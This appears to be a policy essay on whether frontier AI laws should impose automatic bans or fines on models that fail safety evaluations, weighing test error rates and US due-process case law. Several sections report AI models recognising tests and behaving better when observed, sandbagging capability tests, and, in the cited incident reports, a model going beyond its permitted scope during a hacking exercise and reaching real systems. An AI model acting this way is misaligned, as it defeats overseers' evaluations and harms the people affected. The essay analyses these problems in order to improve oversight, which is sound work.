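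Frontier AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that only a handful of companies develop frontier models and that much of the relevant expertise is in private industry. Regulators therefore need to collaborate with the companies they supervise, which is why the chapter warns about capture. It also warns that broad principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions, whereas a specific rule formally treats everyone the same.

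A fixed rule doesn't end lobbying, since companies can still try to influence the test and the threshold. But it gives each company less reason to pay for lobbying, because a weaker threshold helps its competitors just as much. It also makes the result public. On the other hand, companies can share the cost through a trade association, and one successful campaign would weaken the rule for every model until somebody changed it back.

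Applying the same rule to every model can also be unfair. The imagined clause treats a model with a thousand users like one with a hundred million. It bans a model that gives 20 compliant answers but not one that gives 19, and the ban is the same for 200 answers as for 20. An official could take account of these differences, but the discretion to do so is hard to separate from the power to play favourites.

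### The cost of deciding in advance

The case for judgment starts with the cost of writing a good rule. In the standard analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives, while a ban on driving "too fast" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as too fast.

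A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right answer for cases that haven't happened yet. But a standard takes more work to use, because every company has to guess what it requires and every enforcer has to decide whether it was met. Rules are therefore better when similar cases keep coming up, and standards are better for rare or varied ones.

Suppose the imagined clause and its test set cost $10 million to write and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a duty to have "adequate safeguards" costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply. With these invented figures, the clause becomes cheaper overall after 20 models. If the test becomes outdated and has to be replaced every year for another $10 million, the clause needs about 22 models a year to pay for itself, because lawmakers write the duty only once. That is a lot for an industry with a handful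 of leading developers, although the number would be easier to reach if every significant update had to be evaluated again.

Kaplow adds that rules can improve compliance, apart from any effect on administrative costs, because people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires. If the 200 requests are public, a developer can run them before release and see whether it has a problem, but it can't run a similar check for a requirement as vague as "adequate".

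He also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule can be complicated and a standard can be crude, so it is misleading to conclude that rules are crude by comparing a simple one with a careful judgment that weighs many factors. The imagined clause could set one threshold for models sold with a content filter and another for models sold without one. Each refinement makes the clause fairer, but also costs more and creates another boundary for developers to exploit.

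These arguments are about how precise a rule should be and don't directly address automatic sanctions. A speed limit is precise, yet a police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning. Schuett and colleagues leave enforcement out of their framework and consider only how specific a duty should be. The arguments for precise rules therefore support the threshold of 20 answers but don't show that the ban should follow automatically. The arguments against precise rules count against the whole clause, because an automatic sanction needs a precise trigger.

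### When the test stops tracking the danger

The 200 requests matter only as an easily measured proxy for the help a model could give someone planning serious harm. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines legal rules whose proxies fail to serve the rules' purpose. Following the philosopher Frederick Schauer, the article calls a rule over-inclusive if it catches cases it shouldn't and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should catch.

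The imagined clause could easily be both too broad and too narrow. It would block a model that gave 22 answers containing nothing dangerous, and permit one that refused all 200 requests but explained an attack that nobody had thought of when the test was written. Some error of this kind is acceptable. A speed limit is more useful than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50.

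A fixed rule's error can grow quickly when the rule governs new technology. LawAI gives the example of US export controls on supercomputers, which set a limit based on the number of operations a computer could perform each second. The limit was 195 million in 1991. The government raised it to 1.5 billion in 1994, 7 billion in 1996 and, after several more increases, 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept computing power from anyone, but it stayed in force until 2006.

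Laws also usually use computing power as a proxy to decide which AI models they cover. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this threshold would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

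Officials with discretion can soften an over-inclusive rule by not enforcing it, but that can also keep a bad rule in force. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which would make much of the population criminals. Prosecutors charged only a few people on that basis, and courts took years to narrow the law. Nevada's legislature, by contrast, had to replace a driverless-car law that accidentally covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, because enforcing it would have effectively banned most new models. An automatic sanction with an absurd trigger would probably create the same pressure for a quick repair, though the first developers it caught would be sanctioned before the rule was fixed.

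LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still works, and updating it quickly. A statement of purpose guides whoever interprets the rule, so it does little for a fully automatic sanction. Fast updates suit such a sanction much better. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia sold modified versions that complied with the limits. The Commerce Department later announced a rule that covered those chips too. That rule took effect in less than a week, which is encouraging, but the loophole had already been open for about a year.

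*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that a fixed test of resistance to jailbreaks will inevitably lose its value as developers optimise their models to pass it. It recommends that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone confirms that it still works. If sanctions were automatic, the law would also have to specify what happens to existing bans when the test expires.

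Schuett and colleagues apply their framework to nine AI safety practices and conclude that duties to evaluate models should stay abstract for now in statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards. They call the field "more art than science". They want regulators to have considerable discretion at first, with more specific rules as good practice emerges. They wrote in 2024, but major risks still lack agreed evaluation methods, so this part of their reasoning holds up.

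The chapter's proposals are closer to the imagined clause than that conclusion suggests. For preventing misuse, the chapter proposes that standards bodies set objectives, such as a level of robustness to jailbreaking, and let developers choose how to meet them. The clause does roughly this, but in binding law and with a penalty. The chapter also says that duties to report information can already be quite specific, which makes a missing report a much easier trigger for sanctions than a bad result.

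Regulation can also move from rules to principles. The chapter describes how US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Starting mild and escalating

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a different case for judgment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), arguing that a regulator should choose its response according to how the company behaves. The regulator starts with persuasion and advice at the base of their pyramid model, where most cases end. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and fines towards suspending or revoking a licence, and it moves back down when the company cooperates.

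One argument for official judgment is that companies break rules for different reasons. Some make honest mistakes, and punishing these can turn a cooperative company into an opponent that hides information and fights every request. Others weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the penalty, and respond only to penalties. A regulator usually can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, so it tries cooperation first and learns from the response. If a model answered 22 test requests it should have refused, the regulator might give the developer two weeks to fix the safeguards, fine the developer if it did nothing, and ban the model if the developer still refused.

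This works best when the regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly and early failures do little damage. Frontier AI meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. If one release could help someone build a biological weapon, or if the developer publishes the model's weights and can't take them back, a warning after release would do little good. The regulator would have to go through the milder steps before the model was released.

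The pyramid also depends on a believable threat at the top, so it faces the same problem as the flood plain example. A developer that doubts the regulator will ever ban a popular model has little reason to cooperate at the lower steps. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting officials choose the early steps and making the last one automatic, for example after a model fails three official tests in a row. Cooperation also creates a risk of capture. To reduce that risk, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations.

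### The incentive not to look

A developer can respond to a penalty for bad evaluation results by making its model safer or by finding or reporting fewer problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing those properties. They are discussing which models a law should cover, but the incentive is at least as strong when a finding automatically triggers a ban.

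More certain sanctions deter developers from releasing failed models, but they also give developers more reason to avoid thorough testing. Suppose a block would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer expects thorough testing to record a failure with a probability of 30% and superficial testing with a probability of 10%. If the regulator blocks 20% of failed models, the expected cost of a block is $6 million with thorough testing and $2 million with superficial testing, so the developer saves $4 million by testing superficially. If 95% of failures lead to a block, the expected costs are $28.5 million and $9.5 million, and the saving is $19 million, almost five times as much.

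A certain penalty also makes real safeguards more valuable, because a safer model fails less often. But if those safeguards cost $15 million and superficial testing costs nothing extra, a developer that cares only about money will choose superficial testing. It could legally do this by stopping a test early or by not starting research that might reveal a problem. Discretionary enforcement, lawsuits and bad publicity create the same incentive, but it is weaker when the penalty is less certain.

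The obvious reply is to have someone other than the developer run the test. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that developers hire government-accredited auditors to check their results, and that regulators sometimes audit models themselves. This would work fairly well for the imagined clause, since outsiders can send a model 200 requests without much help.

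An automatic sanction would work less well for tests of dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues explain that testers can significantly raise a model's measured ability by giving it tools, writing better prompts or training it further, and that a developer's own staff know best what works for their model. A developer facing a ban has no reason to share those techniques. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers' own investigations for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and far more independent testing.

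A law can also punish developers for not testing. Ayobami would impose large fines or suspend some activities if a developer released a model without the required outside testing. A developer that concealed risks or falsified results could lose its licence and pay a share of its global revenue. The penalty for not testing needs to be at least as large as the loss from failing the test. At $1 million a day, the amount in several of the bills in Congress, a developer could refuse testing for 100 days before its fines reached the $100 million that a block would cost it. A simple solution is to keep untested models off the market, so that refusing the test is no better than failing it.

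An automatic sanction suits a violation such as skipping a required test, because it is easy to prove. Lack of effort is much harder to prove. Someone would have to judge whether the developer looked hard enough for problems, and automatic sanctions are supposed to avoid that kind of decision.

The law could waive the fine for a developer that discovers a danger itself, reports it promptly and starts to fix it. This would remove a reason to hide bad news, provided that the law defines "promptly" and denies the waiver to a developer that reports only when an inspector is about to discover the danger.

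But developers often have more to fear from the ban than from the fine. A developer that reports a problem before release owes no fine under the imagined clause, but still loses the $100 million if the ban applies. Lifting the ban to reward honesty would put a dangerous model on the market. The law can safely offer at most a faster release, such as by retesting the model within days of a repair, and even that leaves an honest developer worse off than one that never looked for the problem.

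Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying regulation to companies based on their size, for example to those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer can't escape such a law by staying ignorant about its models. This settles who must test and report, but not what should happen after a model fails a test.

A legislature could also attach the automatic ban to the official test alone, and require developers to report their own research findings without any automatic penalty. Researchers could then keep looking for dangers with less fear that their findings would stop a release. If they found a danger that the 200 requests didn't cover, an official would have to decide what to do about it.

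## How reliable AI safety evaluations are as triggers

When a sanction is automatic, any error in the test result leads to a wrong decision. The test can fail a model that meets the standard (a false trigger) or pass one that doesn't (a missed trigger). Some of these errors happen by chance, and their rate can be calculated exactly. The rest come from how the test is designed and marked, and from models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

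### Sampling error on the imagined clause

Suppose the 200 requests are a random sample of all the harmful requests that users might send. The model's true rate is the share of that larger set it would comply with, and the clause aims to stop models whose true rate is 10% or more. Testers see only the sample. If the true rate is p, the probability that a model gives at least 20 compliant answers, and so fails, is:

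> P(fail) = Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed from k = 20 to k = 200

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of 200. A model with a true rate of 8% meets the standard but fails the evaluation 17.9% of the time. A model with a true rate of 12% should fail but passes 16.4% of the time. At exactly 10%, a model fails 53% of the time.

These error rates can make most bans mistaken when good models far outnumber bad ones. If 90 of every 100 models had a true rate of 8% and the other 10 had a true rate of 12%, the clause would ban about 16 of the good models and 8 of the bad ones, so two-thirds of the bans would be false triggers.

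A drafter can change the test in several ways:

| Design of the test | False trigger, true rate 8% | Missed trigger, true rate 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 requests, fail at 20 | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| 2,000 requests, fail at 200 | 0.08% | 0.22% |
| Two tests of 200, sanction only if the model fails both | 3.2% | 30.1% |
| The same two tests added together, fail at 40 of 400 | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 200 requests, fail at 28 | 0.3% | 78% |

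Using 2,000 requests almost eliminates both errors for these two models. It helps much less near the limit, where a model with a true rate of 9.5% would still fail about 23% of the time. The extra requests also have to differ from the original 200. If testers reword each original request in ten ways and the model treats all ten alike, the larger test is no more accurate than the smaller one.

Requiring a second failed test protects developers but lets nearly twice as many bad models through. Adding the two results together uses the same 400 requests and lowers both kinds of error. If the law requires 95% confidence that the true rate is above 10%, the trigger rises to 28 answers, and most models with a true rate of 12% don't reach it (last row of the table).

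The imagined clause lifts the ban once the model passes a new test, so a developer could keep retesting an unchanged model until it passes. A model with a true rate of 12% has a 59% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the number of retests or count all the results together.

Laws would probably require several tests, covering risks such as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception. If a model that meets every standard takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-trigger rate, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Lowering this to 5% would require a false-trigger rate of about 0.5% on each test. Unless the tests were also made larger, they would then miss more models that should trigger sanctions.

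### Errors that a bigger test does not cure

People take a long time to read 2,000 answers, so another AI model usually marks them. Suppose the grader catches 95% of the answers that really comply but also marks 3% of the harmless ones as compliant. A model that actually complies with 8% of requests would then appear to comply with 10.4%, and would fail about 60% of the time on a test of 200 requests. With 2,000 requests it would fail about 71% of the time, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the grader's bias.

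How a test is set up can also change its result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a related field. It asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best and worst models were 0.13 apart, but some scores fell by up to 0.08 when every model got the same questions instead of the ones that worked best for it. The ranking could also depend on which company's models had produced the real-use transcripts. Tests of harmful requests measure something else, but it would be surprising if wording had no effect on them.

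Results also vary between runs of the same test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in 2026 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. If the true rate was 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

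Sometimes the test itself is set up wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the open internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case only while preparing files for an outside evaluator. It then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

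Prompt review could correct a result like this, but under the fully automatic form the result would stand. US courts have faced a similar problem with faulty breath-test machines.

Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train their models. Suppose half of the 200 requests are on the internet and the model has learned to refuse exactly those. It might comply with 18% of the requests it hasn't seen and still score 9%. This can happen without the developer intending it, although a company that faces a ban has little reason to search its data for the official questions. Fresh, secret questions would solve this problem but create a legal one, because developers couldn't check in advance exactly what the law required of them.

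Tests also become outdated when they saturate, meaning that nearly all new models reach the top of the scale and the test no longer distinguishes between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is interpreting the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. If a capability trigger used a saturated test, nearly every new model would set it off. The legislature would then have to ban them all or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold on the same test would measure very little.

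The score may also be a poor indicator of real harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers capabilities a better proxy for risk than computing power, though harder to measure. An estimate of the risk itself would be ideal, but such estimates are still highly unreliable. An automatic sanction needs a measure that is both reliable and closely tied to the harm, and none yet exists for the gravest AI risks.

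### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. This is a problem for any behaviour test, since a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed will pass.

Li and colleagues' study used transcripts from 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. When a test transcript was compared with a real one, the 12 models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with Anthropic's rate rising from 76% to 89% and Google's from 76% to 87%. StrongREJECT, one of the study's benchmarks, consists of harmful requests much like those in the imagined clause. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 90% of those transcripts as tests, even on the question that worked least well for it.

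The finding holds beyond a single benchmark. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose work Li and colleagues extended, tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for longer tasks in which a model acts as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and found that all six internally distinguish tests from real use.

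Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In one part of the study, six models also labelled real conversations as tests about half the time. A model that often treats everyday use as a possible test might behave well there too, which would narrow the gap between its test results and its real behaviour.

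Models do seem to notice tests without being prompted, though. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Those figures probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one and not mention it. Recognising a test also seems to affect how a model behaves, since several experiments that changed a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its behaviour on safety tests.

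The size of those effects is hard to judge in a particular case. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Both had far more evidence than a pass or fail mark would provide.

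The imagined clause would be vulnerable to the same confusion. Suppose a model complies with 15% of harmful requests from real users, but recognises 40% of the official requests as tests and refuses those. Its expected compliance rate on the test is 9%. It would pass about two-thirds of the time on 200 requests and about 93% of the time on 2,000, so a larger test would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

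Models can also score below their ability on a capability test, which evaluators call sandbagging. This is harder to detect than bad behaviour, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or hides it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes this warning to argue that EU evaluators need deep access to models, including their internal reasoning.

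### Why missed triggers are the larger worry

Random error produces false and missed triggers in similar numbers, but most other errors lead to missed triggers. Leaked questions, tests that the model recognises, sandbagging, and testers who lack time or skill all make a dangerous model look safer than it is. But a careless grader can make a safe model fail, and Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no real consequences.

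Developers will also find and correct false triggers much more often than missed ones. A company that loses $100 million to a mistaken ban will pay experts to regrade every answer, but it has no reason to appeal when its dangerous model passes, and the people the model might harm don't know there was anything to contest. A law that adds appeals and reviews only after failed tests will steadily reduce false triggers without reducing missed ones.

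False and missed triggers also differ in their consequences. A wrongly banned model can still go on sale later, but the delay does considerable harm to its developer and to the people who would have used it. It also postpones what may be a lot of good if the model finds security flaws or helps doctors. The release of a dangerous model's weights, however, is permanent. For the catastrophic harms that the main American bills address, one missed trigger could therefore do more damage than many false ones.

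An automatic sanction can fail to trigger because an evaluation is late, even if no evaluation gives a wrong result. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require a government evaluation before release but let the developer release the model if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement is only as strong as the government's capacity to test every frontier model in time. An automatic ban with the same exception would have the same weakness.

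Lowering the threshold for failure from 20 compliant answers to 10 would mean the clause missed far fewer bad models, but it would also ban nearly all models with a true rate of 8%. It would do little about a model that recognises the test every time, because such a model could score zero.

### What evaluators say their tests can support

Evaluators rarely treat a test score as enough to make a decision. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident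 assessment would require more time, tests and information.

That is a reasonable way to reach a judgment but a poor basis for an automatic pass. A capability trigger needs the upper limit that METR couldn't provide.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own arguments that its models are safe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

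The next review covered the risk of misalignment, in which models secretly pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they based this best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

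The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review matters for automatic sanctions because a "low risk" conclusion can be correct for reasons that won't last. A pass that depends on weak capabilities no longer holds once capabilities improve, even if the model's behaviour and the developer's safeguards stay the same.

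Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of these limits, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and may recognize tests more often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs too often stated that it was being tested. A fully automatic sanction does not allow for withholding a result in this way. The law would have to add a third result, "inconclusive", and specify whether a model that receives it may be sold.

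A model may also cross a threshold while posing little risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These views are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. But a law that banned models for crossing that threshold might have banned ones that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk.

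More access doesn't always settle such questions. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the wider point that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

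Research on thresholds supports a similar caution. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. Other industries use such limits. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

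*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI and to help set capability thresholds, but never as the sole basis of a strict decision rule. AI risk estimates are too unreliable for that, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. The paper also argues that setting risk thresholds in advance makes it more likely that someone will act on a high estimate, and leaves less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Its advice is therefore a strong argument against an automatic ban based on an estimated probability of disaster, but a much weaker one against capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

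### The same tests in an official's hands

These problems don't show that discretion would work better, because an official who decides whether to block a model relies on the same graders, leaked questions and models that recognise tests. If a dangerous model gets a reassuring score of 9%, the official will probably not block it.

An official can at least weigh several imperfect pieces of evidence together, as METR did for Claude Mythos 5, and ask for more testing when the result is unclear. How much this helps depends on whether the official wants to know the answer. Judgment also lets people describe a borderline result in the way that suits them. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two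 and described a higher overall figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

A fixed limit of two would have treated 1.97 as a pass, but the developer couldn't have decided afterwards what counted as close enough. Discretion makes the error less visible because no one has to state in advance what result would have led to a ban.

Some tests are also much easier to score than tests of model behaviour. For instance, an inspector can check whether a developer requires two people to approve any copy of a model's weights. Khan considers transparency requirements the most ready to enforce of the duties in OpenAI's proposal, because companies already publish safety frameworks and existing laws provide templates.

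A simple check can miss important failures. Khan notes that the annual audit in the proposal would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. A company could file an empty assessment on time every year. Security controls can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests, had a gap for eleven months. Checking that the filter existed would not have revealed the gap; someone had to test whether it covered all the traffic.

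### What a test would need

A test would need several properties before a sanction could rest on it:

- Its error rates are known, and the law states which error it prefers. With 2,000 varied requests, the testers could leave a margin around the limit and send results between, say, 9% and 11% to a second test, adding the two counts together.
- Different testers get the same result. A second laboratory should be able to repeat the test on the same version of the model.
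- Someone has checked the grader against human experts on a sample of answers. If it marks 3% of harmless answers as compliant, the threshold has to allow for that.
- The questions are new to the model. This means drawing them from a large pool, replacing those that leak, and preventing the developer from identifying test traffic. The draft EU rules that Uuk discusses would let the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track its tests.
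- The model can't easily distinguish the test from real use. Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable a test is alongside its results, and a law could refuse to accept a pass on a test that models recognise too easily.
- Evaluators have enough time and access. Uuk argues that they need both the version for sale and one without its safeguards, because the first shows the remaining risk and the second what the model could do if the safeguards failed.
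- Experts can explain how the score relates to a particular harm, and have evidence for it. They also have to confirm regularly that the test isn't saturated.

Evaluations cost money, and RAND notes that regulators have no established method for deciding how much evaluation is proportionate, so a developer could contest the burden of the test as well as its result.

The imagined clause could acquire some of these properties fairly soon. Testers already know how to write more requests, repeat a test and check a grader, and compliance with a harmful request is easier to observe than a hidden goal. Keeping a model from recognizing the test is the hardest part, and the link between 20 compliant answers and an actual attack is still mostly an assumption. Tests for hidden goals or for the upper limit of a model's abilities are further from having these properties.

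## United States court rulings on penalties that follow from a test

The US Constitution lets the government act on a test that is sometimes wrong, but it usually requires due process, meaning notice and a fair hearing before, or soon after, the government takes away something of value. The leading cases concern disability benefits, driving licences, a racehorse and ground beef. A court would look to these cases if a developer challenged the imagined clause, and they suggest different answers for the release ban and the daily fine.

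### What hearing the Constitution requires

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell set out the test that courts still use. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency told him it thought his disability had ended and invited him to reply in writing. He disagreed, and the government stopped the payments. A full hearing was available only afterwards, and people in his position waited more than a year for a decision. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first.

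The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far more procedure would lower that risk
- the public interest, including the cost and delay that more procedure would bring.

Eldridge would receive back payments if he won, so he stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. The decision to end his benefits rested mostly on doctors' reports, which Powell considered fairly reliable. If payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one.

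Powell measured the risk of error over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Critics of the procedure pointed to a reversal rate of 58.6% among certain appealed decisions. The rate across all decisions, appealed or not, was 3.3%, and Powell treated neither figure as decisive. A procedure can satisfy this test and still seriously harm people waiting for a hearing. In dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

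The ruling was only about timing. Some kind of hearing still has to take place before a loss becomes final.

### Automatic loss of a driving licence

Illinois law gave a state official, the Secretary of State, discretion to revoke the licence of a driver whose convictions showed "disrespect for the traffic laws". The Secretary replaced most of that discretion with a regulation under which anyone with three suspensions in ten years lost their licence. In 1975 a truck driver named Love, who already had two suspensions, received his third speeding conviction within a year. Illinois revoked his licence and offered a hearing afterwards.

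In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of Love's driving licence. Such decisions were "largely automatic", which left little room for error beyond clerical mistakes. Love had already had the chance of a full court hearing on each conviction and didn't dispute the convictions, so he could only have used another hearing to ask for leniency. The Court also praised the Secretary's rule because it let drivers know more precisely what would lead to revocation and treated similar drivers alike.

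This strongly supports replacing discretion with a fixed rule. Justice John Paul Stevens added that the Court had not approved revoking a licence on an official's one-sided judgment that a driver lacked respect for the law. So the less judgment a trigger involves, the easier it is to postpone the hearing. But Love's case was easy because courts had already examined the conduct that led to the penalty, and under the imagined clause no court would have examined the 20 compliant answers before the ban began.

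In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a penalty triggered by an event that no court had examined. Massachusetts suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. Donald Montrym refused one after a collision in 1976, then spoke to his lawyer and asked for the test about 20 minutes after refusing, but the police wouldn't give it to him. A state court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently because the police had refused the test, but the licensing official still suspended Montrym's licence because the law required it.

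The Court upheld, by five votes to four, the Massachusetts law suspending the licences of drivers who refused the test. A refusal is a simple fact that a trained officer sees directly, and the state required a second witness and a sworn report. Drivers could get a hearing on the day they gave up their licences. The majority called the "summary and automatic character" of the suspension critical, because a right to a prior hearing would give drivers a reason to refuse the test and delay the suspension. The Court had earlier let officials seize mislabelled drugs and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, and it thought the case for removing drunk drivers from the road was at least as strong.

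Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the police account of a disputed encounter can be wrong, and that a later hearing can shorten a suspension but not undo it. He also pointed out that drivers lost their licenses for refusing to cooperate, not for driving drunk. Massachusetts didn't immediately suspend the licenses of drivers who took the test and failed. *Mackey* therefore most directly supports an automatic ban on models whose developers refuse testing.

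### The racehorse that tested positive

The Supreme Court's *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is a closer match for a failed evaluation. John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. One of his horses passed a blood test before a race, but a urine test afterward found Lasix, a diuretic that may improve a horse's performance. Under the state's rules, a positive test created a rebuttable presumption that the trainer had drugged the horse or negligently failed to protect it. The racing board suspended Barchi for 15 days without a full hearing.

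The two tests were of different types, so the negative result didn't prove the positive one wrong. But Barchi still had grounds to contest his suspension, and he stood to lose more than the 15 days of work. According to the lower court's ruling in *Barchi v. Sarafan*, the state didn't dispute that a suspended trainer could lose horses from his stable permanently, even if the suspension was a mistake.

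Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that the state could suspend a trainer before a full hearing if it had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that the trainer had at least been negligent. The positive test and the presumption were enough to establish probable cause. But the Court also held that the state had violated the Constitution by not assuring Barchi a prompt hearing after the suspension. The law set no date for the hearing, and the board could take another 30 days to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. In a separate opinion, four justices said the state should hold the full hearing before suspending a trainer or immediately afterwards, while the hearing could still prevent the harm from the suspension.

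The lower court had also upheld the presumption against the trainer. That is encouraging for the rebuttable-presumption form of the imagined clause.

### When a test doesn't show what the statute requires

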